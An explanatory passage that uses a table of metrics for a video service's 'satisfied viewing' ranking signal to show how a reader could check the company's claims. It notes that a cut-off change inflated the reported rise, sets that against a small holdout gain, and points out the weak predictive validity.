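| Sample | 200,000 randomly chosen viewings a week, each of at least ten seconds; 4% of viewers answer. After correction for response bias, 64% are satisfied (uncorrected: 71%). |
| Prediction accuracy | Correct for 74% of answers kept out of training. Always guessing "satisfied" would be correct for 64%. |
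| Weight | 2. Multiplied by the standard deviation of the prediction: 0.30, compared with 0.50 for viewing time and 0.06 for likes. |
| Outside validation | A university asked 3,000 volunteers whether their week's viewing had been time well spent. Correlation with the service's predictions for the same people: 0.31. |
| Change log | 1 March: four stars now count as well as five, which raised the satisfied share from 41% to 64%. 9 June: weight raised from 1.5 to 2. |
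| Holdout result | After 12 months, 64.0% satisfied with the new system and 62.4% with the old one (difference 1.6 points, 95% interval 0.9 to 2.3). Viewing time down 2%. No measurable change in wellbeing. An outside auditor checked both groups. |

A reader of this page could reject a claim that satisfaction had risen by 23 points, because the change log shows that the jump came from a new cut-off. The holdout gives a much smaller but more believable gain of 1.6 points. The fall in viewing time is also useful, since it shows that the company kept a set of changes that raised satisfaction but reduced engagement.

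The page also reveals weaknesses that the phrase "satisfied viewing" would hide. Viewing time still influences the ranking more than satisfaction does. The predictions are only ten points better than a constant guess, and a correlation of 0.31 means they account for about a tenth of the variation in how people judged their week. A critic could reasonably argue that the service should improve its survey model before giving it more weight.

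A spammer would learn little from the page except that viewers should still be glad the next day that they watched a video. The page contains no detection thresholds, and the service could withhold those without making its claim about satisfaction harder to check.
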